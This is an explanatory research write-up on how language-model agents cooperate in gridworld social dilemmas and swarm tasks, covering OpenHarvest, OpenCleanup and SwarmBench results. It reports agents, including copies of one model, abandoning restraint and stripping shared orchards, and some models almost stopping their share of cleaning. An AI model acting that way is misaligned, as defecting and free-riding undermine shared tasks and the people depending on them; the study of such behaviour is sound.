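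Even so, every team ate its last apple before the trial ended. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchards alive much longer than the other models, and its agents earned 13.5 points each per trial, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol and 8.3 to 9.3 for the rest. Much of this lead came from eating apples at the stage when they were worth the most points. Claude's agents ate 72% of their apples at that stage, compared with 52% for GPT-6 Sol's. Dividing points by average points per apple suggests that Claude's agents ate about 16 apples each and the others about 14, so restraint seems to have added only a few apples.

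Even Claude's orchards lasted longest in the second trial and died sooner in later ones. From the third trial on, almost all of its agents noted that holding back didn't benefit them because others stripped the patches anyway. Since all five agents were copies of the same model, each gave up restraint partly in response to agents that reasoned as it did. They were right about the incentives, because the Schelling diagram for OpenHarvest shows that an agent earns more reward by defecting, however many others cooperate.

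Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped showing restraint and earned no more than the others. In OpenCleanup, it did a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning. Claude earned far less than it had among its own copies, but the mixed team still ate more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. Like the others, Claude's agent saw only its own apple count, and it noted that one teammate never cleaned. So seeing only its own reward doesn't necessarily make an agent free-ride. Claude's cleaning doesn't prove it was generous, though, since cleaning can be the best selfish choice when too few others do it.

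### What a wider view changes

The window in *OpenSocialJax* always had the same size, so the study can't show whether agents would clean more if they saw more. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, did vary the view, using five cooperative gridworld tasks called SwarmBench. They compared windows of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 cells for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model. They give exact scores for the 5 × 5 window, but plot the others and describe the differences in words:

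| Task | What earns points | Score with 5 × 5 | From 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 | From 5 × 5 to 7 × 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | Surrounding a fast prey | 8.8 | Better | Little gain |
| Synchronization | All switching to the same state | 3.4 | Better | Little gain |
| Foraging | Carrying food to a nest | 5.8 | Better | Little gain |
| Flocking | Forming a given shape | 9.4 | Better | Little gain |
| Transport | Pushing a block out of an exit and escaping quickly | 0 | Not described | Slightly worse |

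The Transport score is for an irregular block, but Ruan and colleagues used an easier square block to compare window sizes. Scores also varied a lot between runs. In Foraging, five runs averaged 5.8 with a standard deviation of 4.35, so a small difference between two window sizes could easily be chance.

Ruan and colleagues suggest that a 7 × 7 window may overload the model with irrelevant details. They didn't test this, and the leveling-off can also occur without language models. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) reports that other kinds of gridworld agents behaved much the same with a 3 × 3 view as with none, and with a 9 × 9 view as with a 7 × 7 one. The leveling-off may instead occur because distant cells matter less for the next few steps.

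The window in SwarmBench also limited communication, because a message reached only agents within the sender's view. A wider window therefore let agents see more of the grid and receive messages from more agents. The viewing and messaging ranges can differ, as in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), where agents on a 30 × 30 map saw 5 × 5 cells but could exchange messages within 7 × 7. Varying one range while fixing the other would separate their effects.

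Some of the difficulty may be unrelated to teammates. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that single agents did poorly in gridworlds with a limited view and kept retracing their steps, so its main experiments used full view. Many newer models also struggled to coordinate. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), agents averaged about 6% of the possible score at every level of difficulty, and larger open models were not consistently better.

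A limited view can also slow agents down without preventing them from succeeding. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) tested pairs of agents in a simulated household rather than a gridworld. With the Llama 70B model, pairs completed 76.9% of tasks both with a full view and when each agent saw only part of the house but could share what it knew about objects. They needed 1,742 steps with the full view and 3,041 with the limited one. These agents had a common goal, so the limited view only slowed them down. But in Clean Up, an agent that takes longer to notice a dirty river leaves more of the cleaning to whoever notices first.
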